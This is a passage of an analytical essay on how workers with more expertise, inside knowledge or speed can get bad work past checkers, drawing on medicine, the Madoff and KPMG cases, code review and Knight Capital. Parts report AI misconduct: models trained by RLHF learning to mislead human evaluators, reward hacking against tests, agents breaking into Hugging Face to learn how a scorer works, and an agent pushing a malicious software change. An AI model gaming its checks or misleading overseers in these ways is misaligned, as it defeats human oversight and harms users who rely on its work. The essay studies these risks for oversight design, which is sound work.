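*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016), a study of childbirth, goes furthest in separating knowledge from other explanations. American obstetricians typically earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal delivery, and a woman in labor can hardly get a second opinion. Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families. Their California data covered about 580,000 first births, including 3,286 to physicians.

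In ordinary California hospitals, 29.1% of mothers who were not physicians had a caesarean. After adjustment for age, health and other factors, the rate for physicians was 2.1 percentage points lower, a difference of about 7%. In Texas the difference was 8.5%. In their summary, Johnson and Rehavi give the overall effect as about 10% and attribute a quarter of it to physicians choosing different hospitals and obstetricians. In their conclusion, they give the effect as 7.5% and attribute a fifth of it to those choices.

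Several details suggest that the physicians' knowledge explains the difference. Physicians were as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, for which the guidelines are fairly clear. The whole difference in California came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on during labor, when there is more room for judgement. In Texas, physicians in fields relevant to childbirth or surgery had a rate about 4 percentage points below that of non-physicians, compared with about 1 point below for physicians in other fields. Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out that obstetricians were just being courteous to colleagues, but that would explain the Texas pattern only if they were more courteous to some specialists, such as pediatricians, than to others, such as psychiatrists.

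Johnson and Rehavi also studied California hospitals where the financial incentive was reversed. These hospitals belong to an insurer that pays most of its doctors a salary and saves money when they perform fewer caesareans. Mothers who weren't physicians had a caesarean rate almost 5 percentage points lower there than in other hospitals, while the rate for physician mothers was about the same in both. Only 520 physicians gave birth in the insurer's hospitals, so the margin of error is several points. Still, the pattern is consistent with financial incentives influencing treatment mainly when the patient can't judge it. The physicians and their babies also had fewer complications overall, so the extra operations on other women probably weren't making those women safer.

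The obstetricians gained very little from this. They earned about $370 more for a caesarean, so two extra caesareans per hundred births brought them roughly $7 per birth. A caesarean adds around $6,000 to the hospital's charges, or about $120 per birth at the same rate, and the mothers had to recover from major surgery. A worker's gain from an expertise gap can thus be much smaller than the harm it causes, and a checker who looks only for large gains will miss such cases.

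Johnson and Rehavi's model describes how informed patients restrain a doctor. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient can judge her own need for surgery. In the simplest version, the doctor recommends a caesarean whenever the patient's need exceeds this threshold:

threshold = medically correct threshold − profit × (1 − p) / 2p

The profit is what the doctor gains from operating, measured against the discomfort of giving bad advice to someone who recognizes it. The threshold is too low by 0.06 times the profit if *p* is 0.9, by half the profit if *p* is 0.5, and by four and a half times the profit if *p* is 0.1. The error grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Real doctors care about their patients, which makes the error smaller. Informed patients also protect everyone else when doctors can't tell who is informed, and even a modest share of them makes a large difference.

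### How the SEC examined Madoff

Professional investigators can also know less than the people they check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's business five times without discovering that it was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, then the SEC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, counted six substantive complaints to the SEC between 1992 and Madoff's confession in 2008 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). One, sent in 2005 and titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs.

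Madoff said that he bought shares in large American companies and limited his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. In 2003 a hedge fund manager told the SEC that the options exchange had recorded far too little trading for this to be true. Understanding this objection required some knowledge of options. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that one SEC team consisted entirely of lawyers who "did not have much experience in equity and options trading."

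The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how two teams of examiners dealt with this. The Washington team investigated whether Madoff was front-running, or trading ahead of a customer's large order to profit from its effect on the price. The hedge fund manager hadn't mentioned front-running, but it was what the team knew best. The New York office delayed its examination considerably to assign someone who supposedly understood options. Madoff then told the New York team he no longer used options, and they dropped the subject, even though the complaint and two press articles contradicted him.

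Both teams had trouble understanding how Madoff carried out his trades. The New York examiners found him "somewhat vague" and relied on what he told them. They never found out how he made his returns, but one examiner came up with an innocent explanation for him, supposing that he had excellent information from brokers in Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized* reports that when investigators questioned him in 2006, he told them, "Some people feel the market." An investigator with trading experience would probably have found that hard to believe, but one without it had little basis for disputing a famous trader's word.

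Yet the SEC could have checked whether the trades existed without understanding the strategy. The Depository Trust Company keeps records of the shares that brokers hold. Consultants working for the SEC Office of Inspector General compared these records with the statements Madoff had sent to a single client fund for 26 January 2005. The statements listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies. According to the depository, his whole firm held 90,200 shares in them, about one four-hundredth as many. After Madoff confessed, the SEC needed only a few days and a phone call to the depository to confirm that he hadn't traded with his investors' money.

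Kotz concluded that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud if it had followed through on any of several attempts to consult third parties. In 1992 its staff got the depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository. The Washington team drafted a letter requesting trading data from an industry regulator but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. The New York office asked a bank that Madoff had named about his trades, and the bank replied that his account had no recent activity. Later, a different team learned that he had held no options on a date they had asked about. The SEC did not follow up on either reply.

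So a mechanical check can still fail if nobody recognizes what its result means. Madoff could also have explained away a mismatch, for example by saying that he had traded in Europe before the American markets opened. To reject this explanation, an examiner would have needed to know that hardly anyone trades American shares there at that hour. That takes some knowledge of the market, though much less than evaluating his strategy would.

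Lack of expertise was only part of the problem. The two teams worked on nearly identical examinations without knowing about each other until Madoff told one of them. Supervisors moved the Washington team to another project and never sent it back. A New York supervisor wouldn't let the examiners contact Madoff's client funds, apparently in part because he feared the funds would sue. Kotz also told the Senate that junior staff had been "too trusting" and had received too little support from their superiors, according to The Washington Times (2009). Better-qualified examiners might also have failed under these conditions.

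Some industry leaders considered the strategy Madoff described common and unsophisticated, and several private firms decided against investing with him because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. These firms had no legal power to demand his records, but they understood the business. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, which persuaded some of them to invest. The failed examinations therefore did more harm than no examinations would have. Prosecutors put the total losses at between $13 billion and $65 billion.

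### What keeps the cost down

Except in Madoff's case, these losses are fairly small. Clients of estate agents lose a few percent of the price of a house, and perhaps two mothers in a hundred have a caesarean that a better-informed patient would have avoided. People routinely rely on doctors, lawyers and mechanics whose work they can't check, and mostly do well out of it. The economist Robin Hanson has found reassurance about AI in how well people manage with agents who know more than they do.

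But the clients in these studies had protections besides their own knowledge. Sharma argued that professionals are restrained by their own standards, their peers, the organizations they work for, and what control clients do have. Clients can often consult a rival expert, avoid experts with bad reputations, or sue. The studies measured losses with these protections in place, so the results don't show how much clients would lose from an expertise gap without them.

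Suppose every available expert were a copy of the same AI model. This is an extreme case, but it would be nearly true inside an organization that does all its skilled work with one supplier's model.

Second opinions would lose the most value. A second surgeon has had different teachers and cases, and may earn nothing from the operation. A second copy of the model might still catch a random slip, especially if it hadn't seen the first copy's reasoning. But if training had given the model a mistaken belief or hidden aim, both copies would have it, so their agreement would give the client much weaker evidence than agreement between two surgeons.

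A developer might train professional norms into a model more reliably than a medical school does with its students, and every copy of the model would then have them. But if the training failed, every copy would share the failure. Honest human professionals can report dishonest ones, but the model would have no better-behaved copies to notice the failure and object.

Reputation might even become a stronger incentive in one respect, because a scandal about one copy would damage the developer's whole business, while a scandal about one surgeon hardly affects other surgeons. But someone has to discover the bad work first, and with credence goods this is usually another expert. Clients also need an alternative to switch to, and in this case they wouldn't have one.

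Liability would probably hold up best, because it can fall on the developer or on the company using the model, neither of which has to be an expert. It works well when the harm is obvious, as when a bridge collapses. But in malpractice cases, courts usually rely on expert witnesses to say what a competent professional would have done. If the only available expert were another copy of the defendant's model, a claimant would struggle to prove that its work was substandard. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the developer pay for certain harms regardless of fault, but that wouldn't help a client who never finds out about the harm, such as one who buys a boiler they don't need.

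If the model knew more than any person, there would also be no informed clients. In Johnson and Rehavi's formula, *p* would be close to zero for everyone, and no knowledgeable minority would protect the rest. Clients' losses would be much harder to measure too. Levitt and Syverson could estimate them because estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, and Johnson and Rehavi could because some patients giving birth are physicians themselves. Researchers couldn't make these comparisons if nobody knew as much as the expert, so clients could be losing far more than 3.7% without anyone being able to tell.

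## When the work is shaped to pass the check

Some workers can get bad work past a more expert checker because they know how the check works. Suppose a company requires a second signature on any invoice over $10,000. A purchasing manager who wants to avoid that check on a $30,000 purchase can ask the supplier to split the bill into four invoices of $7,500. The finance director who would have signed may be a much better judge of prices than the manager, but never sees the invoices.

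How much it helps a worker to know how a check works depends on whether there is an easier way to pass than doing the work properly. Everyone in an accounts office knows how a bank reconciliation works, but this helps a thief little, because the ledger still has to match the bank's statement. Knowing the date of the next cash count is more useful, because a clerk who has taken money from the till can borrow enough to replace it the night before.

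Professional checkers have exploited this kind of knowledge too. The PCAOB inspects the work of accounting firms, including KPMG, one of the four largest. The SEC charged KPMG with altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections (*KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Accountancy Today reports that because earlier inspections had found many deficiencies, senior staff obtained the confidential lists of inspection targets and oversaw revisions to working papers for audits whose reports were already out. According to FindKnowDo's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*, the firm's inspection results improved substantially. That improvement did not require KPMG's staff to become better auditors.

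Auditors try to keep companies from gaining the same advantage by making their tests unpredictable, as the PCAOB requires, but someone who used to plan audits is hard to surprise. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, also requires unpredictable tests. A comparison of its old and new versions by the website Ciferi notes that the revision is more specific about how to do this. The new version, the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

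### Executives who used to be auditors

Fraud examiners traditionally explain fraud by three conditions: a motive, an opportunity, and a way to justify it to oneself. In 2004 David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson added capability. Carcello and Hermanson (2010) explain in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* that even when the other three conditions are present, fraud will not occur unless the person has the necessary knowledge, skill, position and ability to handle stress. This is plausible, but Matei and Bulău note in *Rationalization* that few researchers have tested how the four conditions relate to one another.

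*Do Auditors Recognize the Potential Dark Side of Executives' Accounting Competence?* (Albrecht, Mauldin and Newton, 2018) offers some evidence on how capability combines with motive. The study examined top American executives who had previously been managers or partners in audit firms. Its data covered 3,252 public companies over ten years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Expertise in C-Suite Increases Likelihood of Misstatements* (2018). In an average year, about 12% of the companies had at least one such executive, usually the chief financial officer. About 10% of the financial reports contained misstatements that the companies later corrected.

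The researchers measured the motive by excess pay, the difference between what a company's executives earned and what they would normally earn, estimated from factors such as the company's size and performance and the executives' tenure. They compared companies at the 75th percentile of excess pay with companies at the 25th. The companies with higher excess pay were about 4% more likely to misstate their accounts when no executive was a former auditor, and about 30% more likely when the executives included one. If the companies with lower excess pay misstated 10% of their reports, those with higher excess pay would misstate roughly 10.4% without a former auditor and 13% with one.

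An audit background by itself made no significant difference. It became a risk only when the executive also had a reason to misreport. The researchers had no reason to think former auditors were less honest than other executives, and auditing skill can equally well be used to produce accurate accounts.

The companies' auditors apparently didn't allow for this. They normally charge more when executives have excess pay, but the premium was much smaller when one of those executives was a former auditor, even in companies with a history of pushing their reported earnings upward. Albrecht and her colleagues suggest that auditors trust such executives too much, and point out that auditing standards treat a lack of competence among managers as a risk but omit the risk that comes with high competence. That approach makes much more sense if the main danger is error than if it is fraud.

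The study can't show how much of the effect came from knowing how the check works. Former audit partners know how auditors work and how to negotiate with them, but they are also unusually good accountants, and the study uses the same job history to measure both. The smaller fee premium might also have an innocent cause, such as tidier books or harder bargaining. The data include only misstatements that someone later corrected, so if former auditors hide theirs better, the true effect is larger than 30%.

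An earlier study, *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004), looked at people who knew one particular checker. It examined companies in 1998 and 1999 that employed a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as sales customers haven't yet paid for. They depend partly on management's estimates, so they are a convenient way to adjust profits. Companies with a former partner had larger abnormal accruals, meaning accruals further from what a statistical model predicted, even when compared with companies that had performed similarly.

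More of these companies than expected also just met analysts' earnings forecasts, and fewer just missed them. One would expect this if managers were adjusting profits to reach a target, although large accruals don't prove wrongdoing. The former partners had worked alongside the people now auditing them, so friendship might explain the results as well as inside knowledge does.

### Trying until something passes

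Some workers can get past a check without knowing anything about it if they can keep trying. Suppose that 20% of items are flawed, and that a check passes 10% of flawed items and 90% of good ones. Out of 1,000 items, 20 flawed and 720 good ones pass. Only 20 of the 740 approved items, or 2.7%, are flawed, so the check seems to work well.

Now suppose that the worker may submit each rejected item again, up to ten times in all, without repairing it, and that each check is independent of the ones before. A flawed item fails all ten checks with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of flawed items eventually pass. Nearly all the good items pass as well. The share of approved items that are flawed rises to 14%:

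| Submissions allowed | Flawed items that eventually pass | Approved items that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 41% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 14.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 20.0% |

If work can be resubmitted without limit, everything eventually passes, and the approved items are as bad as if nobody had checked them, even though the checker is just as skilled at the tenth submission as at the first.

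Resubmission does little harm when workers use it to fix flaws. If the worker repaired half of the remaining flawed items before each new attempt, only about 3.6% of approved items would be flawed after ten rounds. Organizations usually allow resubmission because they assume workers will fix what was rejected. Most people do, if only because a colleague would notice the same document coming back unchanged.

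A checker who records rejections can also do much better. In the example without repairs, an item that passes on the first attempt has a 2.7% chance of being flawed. The chance rises to 20% for an item that passes on the second attempt and 69% for one that passes on the third, because good items rarely fail twice. The checker could therefore refuse any item that has already failed twice and lose only 1% of the good items.

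This remedy requires the checker to see the failures. Workers who have their own copy of the check, or can predict its results well, can discard the failures privately and submit only what will pass. The record then shows a series of first-time approvals.

Real checks are rarely independent. An automated test gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, so resubmitting an unchanged program achieves nothing. But a worker can make small changes and try again, and some of them may get the program through the test without fixing the flaw. Producing hundreds of such variants would be tedious for a person, but software can do it easily.

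### Training on approval

Developers train language models in a similar way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. The developer then has the first model produce many outputs and adjusts it to produce more like those the reward model rates highly. If some answers get high ratings for sounding right rather than being right, training makes those more common too. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone.

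This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A simple formula in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against an automatic check instead of human ratings, shows when it does damage:

share of correct outputs = *p* × (1 − *q*)

Let *p* be the share of outputs that the check accepts, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, which pass without being correct. Suppose training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 but also raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but someone watching only the acceptance rate would see a large improvement.

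The result depends on how common hacks are at the start of training. When half of the accepted outputs were initially hacks, acceptance rose and correctness fell for as long as the experiment recorded them. When a tenth were initially hacks, both acceptance and correctness rose throughout. In another case, correctness began to fall only later in training. So training against an imperfect check can still improve the work, at least for a time.

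In the best-known test of this with human checkers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

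They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. All of them earned more for correct judgements. Their approval of the models' outputs rose, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
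|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the evaluators' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's code was harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on those tests. The model's incorrect programs sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though it had never seen the tests. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

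When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between approval and correctness, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the 2024 result

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut each story short, usually leaving the model with about a tenth of it. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an answer for sounding plausible but not for being true. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model chose the same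 letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had ended at around 50%. To isolate the cause, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model failed to improve, but something else in the original setup probably contributed to the decline.

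A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They write that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that there is room for debate about what counts as unintended.

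The critics have the stronger argument that the setup was unusual. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the story from both the model and its judge, and the 2024 paper doesn't mention doing so. But the critics didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. The software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. They don't doubt the general risk, which they say has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

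The correction also fits the argument about parity. Training against a reward model that had no access to the story, and so couldn't check the answers properly, produced persuasive answers, while training with the full story produced correct ones. The correction also gave the worker access to the story, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better checker. Still, it suggests that approval is a reasonable target only when the checker can tell right from wrong. Credence goods are the worst case, because the person giving approval never finds out that it was a mistake.

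One defense is to hide part of the check from the worker. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting this kind of gaming, gives models programming problems with some tests visible and others hidden. A program that games the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. On clearly specified problems, almost no gamed solution passed all the hidden tests, although some honest attempts failed them too.

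Hidden tests need to differ in kind from the ones the worker has practiced on. The evaluators in the 2024 study wrote their own tests on the spot, but those tests were simple, like the ones used to set the model's reward. Similarly, a former auditor could predict a lot about next year's audit without seeing the plan.

### Two incidents in 2026

AI agents have also taken an interest in their checkers outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The same month, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent in one of its tests pressed the maintainer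 of a public software project to approve a malicious change, but the maintainer refused.

The second incident is also a success for human review. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student with no formal role in the check helped the maintainer by warning that the change was malicious. Tips help expose much human fraud too. AISI had switched off some of the model's safeguards, and it isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But it also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

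## When the worker is faster than the checker

The senior programmer at the online shop takes about twenty minutes to review a change, so 120 reviews would fill a 40-hour week. Suppose the shop's coding agents start submitting 300 changes a week. Even though the programmer could understand any of these changes and no agent is trying to hide anything, at most 40% of them will get a proper review.

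Review works like a queue at a counter. The *arrival rate* is the number of items that workers submit per week, and *capacity* is the number that the checker can examine per week. Coverage can stay at 100% as long as arrivals are below capacity, but delays become serious well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, where items arrive at random and some reviews happen to take longer than others, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

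average time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

With a capacity of 120 submissions a week and 100 arrivals, the process takes a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. With 118 arrivals it takes half a week, or 20 working hours, so 18% more submissions make the process take ten times as long.

This happens because the senior can't save up spare time. An hour with nothing to review is lost, while a busy hour leaves a backlog that only spare time can clear. With 100 arrivals a week, a sixth of the senior's time is spare, but with 118 only a sixtieth is. The backlog would take many months to reach its new average, so the staff might think at first that they were keeping up. The model doesn't include reviewers hurrying or working late when the queue grows.

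A small loss of capacity has a similar effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If each review took 11.8% longer, the senior's capacity would fall from 120 to about 107. With arrivals still at 100, the average time would rise from two hours to about five and a half.

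### Delay, skip or skim

Once arrivals exceed capacity, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts. The shop then has to delay some changes, release some without review, or review each one less carefully. Suppose that 5% of changes are flawed and that a careful review catches 60% of the flaws:

| Each week | Changes released | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 submitted, all reviewed | 100 | 2.0 |
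| 300 submitted, 180 delayed | 120 | 2.4 |
| 300 submitted, 180 skipped | 300 | 11.4 |
| 300 submitted, all skimmed, 24% of flaws caught | 300 | 11.4 |
| 300 submitted, all skimmed, 40% of flaws caught | 300 | 9.0 |

If the senior skips 180 changes, coverage is 40%. Of the 15 flawed changes, the senior reads 6 and catches 3.6 on average, so 11.4 escape. Output has tripled, but escaped flaws have risen almost sixfold, because there is more work and a larger share of it is bad.

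Skimming gives each change eight minutes instead of twenty. If the detection rate falls in proportion, from 60% to 24%, skimming lets through as many flaws as skipping. It lets through fewer if many flaws show up in the first few minutes. But a manager can count skipped changes because they have no approval on record, while a skimmed change has the same approval as one the senior read carefully.

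Delay keeps quality up, but the backlog grows by 180 changes a week. After ten weeks, the senior would need 15 weeks to clear it, even if nothing new arrived. By then much of the work may be useless. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that many waiting changes eventually become too out of date to use, and he mentions one open-source project, OpenClaw, that had more than 2,500 of them open.

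### Are reviewers falling behind?

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that others can review before someone merges it into the main code. According to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026.

The most striking figures on review come from companies that sell tools to software teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%.

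Developers merged only 16.2% more pull requests each, though the average pull request was 51.3% larger. In a queue close to capacity, one would expect a moderate increase in work to cause a huge increase in delay. But Faros took its review times from task-tracking software, which records how long a task was marked as in review, not how long anyone spent reading it. There was also no comparison group, so layoffs, reorganizations or harder projects during those two years could have contributed to the delay. The data are mostly about people using AI tools, since agents opened less than 1% of the pull requests on their own.

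The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges is harder to interpret because Faros doesn't give the starting level. The share of merges that went unreviewed could have risen from 2% to 2.6% or from 20% to 26%, and the second would be a much larger loss of review coverage.

Developers report smaller changes. In a survey described in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% said that reviews take longer with AI, 24% said they take less time, and 47% saw no difference. These results and Faros's could both be right if developers were reporting the time they spend reading, while most of the delay Faros measured was time spent waiting.

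CircleCI sells systems that automatically build and test code when somebody changes it. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the average number of these runs in September 2025 was 59% higher than a year earlier. That average mixes two kinds of activity. Programmers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main branch when it's ready. It also hides large differences between teams:

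| Change in daily runs over a year | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median team | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Team at the 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

The median team seems to have been starting more work and getting less through. The decline may have been temporary, since CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that the median team's main-branch runs were flat over the year, while its feature-branch runs rose 7.7%. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that these runs are neither releases to customers nor finished features. The runs also don't measure review. Main-branch runs could fall because reviewers are overwhelmed, because more code fails its tests, or because teams combine several changes into one merge.

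Independent researchers have mostly studied public projects, where they can examine individual pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. So human review of agents' work was becoming more common in these projects, whereas Faros found that companies were merging more work unreviewed.

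Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues say either choice is defensible. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of the human-written ones had no independent reviewer.

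Records can also miss reviews that did happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts every pull request without comments as unreviewed, while acknowledging that someone may have read and approved it silently. Treude and Baltes add that some developers now review code in their conversations with an agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. More reviews of this kind could partly explain the rise in unreviewed merges that Faros found.

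*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 294 popular open-source projects. In 2025 these received 6.8% more pull requests than the previous two years' trend predicted. The share that projects merged was about 1% below the prediction overall, but 18% below it for people who contributed only once. The study didn't identify which pull requests AI had written, and other things may have changed in 2025. Still, an extra 6.8% can cause long delays when a reviewer is already busy. In the simple queue with a capacity of 120, an increase of that size, from 110 arrivals to 117.5, quadruples the average time from arrival to completion.

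Skimming is the hardest response to measure. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at the software company Salesforce rose by about 30% and reviews took longer every quarter. Yet the time spent on the largest pull requests leveled off or fell, which they took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with those changes. They give few numbers, and their article presents a tool that Salesforce built to solve the problem. Some of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected also describe skimming, including one who says that an engineer with 200 pull requests to review every few weeks is "skimming, not reading."

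These studies provide fairly good evidence that review has become a bottleneck in many companies, but mixed evidence on whether a smaller share of work gets reviewed. None of them measured how many flaws got through because reviewers were short of time. Faros found 28.7% more bugs per pull request, but larger pull requests would contain more bugs even if reviewers were as careful as before.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

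Financial firms faced this problem years before software teams did, because computers can place orders much faster than anyone can monitor them. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this account as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

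Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed a new version but missed one of its eight servers, and no second technician checked the installation. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the setting that turned that function on. The old function no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete, because of a change Knight had made in 2005 and never tested. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second.

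Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

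The orders continued while the staff looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new version from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

Anyone who compared the 212 orders coming in with the millions going out could have seen that something was badly wrong, so there was hardly an expertise gap. But Knight had no control that made this comparison. Finding the faulty code took skill and time. Disconnecting the program would have taken much less of both, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do it.

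The amount at stake in such a failure is roughly:

exposure = orders per second × value of each order × seconds until someone stops them

The SEC had made this calculation two years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), using the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Better training might cut the two minutes to one, but the orders would still total $360 million.

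The SEC therefore concluded that controls that don't act before a trade are inadequate. Its market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), calls for controls that reject orders that would take a broker or customer over a preset credit or capital limit, have a price or size out of range, or look like duplicates. These mechanical checks run as fast as the program they restrain, so a capital limit bounds the exposure however quickly the orders come.

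The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Other firms had gaps in their controls too. FINRA's *Market Access*, a summary of examinations by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists some with no limits on orders before they trade. Someone has to notice when an automatic limit is missing, even though the limit doesn't need a fast checker to work.

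### What the remedies cost

The online shop could set a similar limit by capping total refunds at, say, $5,000 an hour. That would limit the damage from any faulty refund code, even if nobody had read it. But the cap would also block honest refunds in the week after Christmas, until someone raised it. A dishonest worker could stay just below it, like the purchasing manager who had a bill split. The market access rule partly deals with this by limiting totals as well as single orders. Limits also do little against harm that is hard to count in advance, such as when a change exposes customers' addresses.

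Another remedy is to slow submissions. Ronacher argues that when one part of a process becomes much faster than the rest, its output has to be throttled, and gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about alternatives to the usual pull request and found that restricting who may submit was the response projects had adopted most often. GitHub now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders, or turn pull requests off.

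Throttling restores coverage by giving up much of the extra speed. If the shop accepts only 100 of the 300 changes its agents could write, it returns to two escaped flaws a week, but also to its old output. Throttling has a further drawback for open-source projects, because their reviewers usually started as outside contributors. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project that shuts out contributors to cope with the volume of submissions may slowly run out of maintainers. It would then have less review capacity than before.

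Sorting work by risk preserves output and focuses review where mistakes would do the most harm. Osmani recommends an automated check and a glance for a change to a setting, but tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a human expert for code that handles payments. Faros also recommends sorting by risk, as do many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection, who expect it to cause less delay than requiring people to review everything.

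How much this helps depends on how good the sorting is. If the senior reads 120 of the 300 changes at random, 11.4 flaws escape. If sorting puts 12 of the 15 flawed changes among those 120, the number falls to 7.8. Even perfect sorting would leave 6, since the senior still misses 40% of the flaws in what they read. That is three times as many as escaped before the agents arrived, when there was a third as much work.

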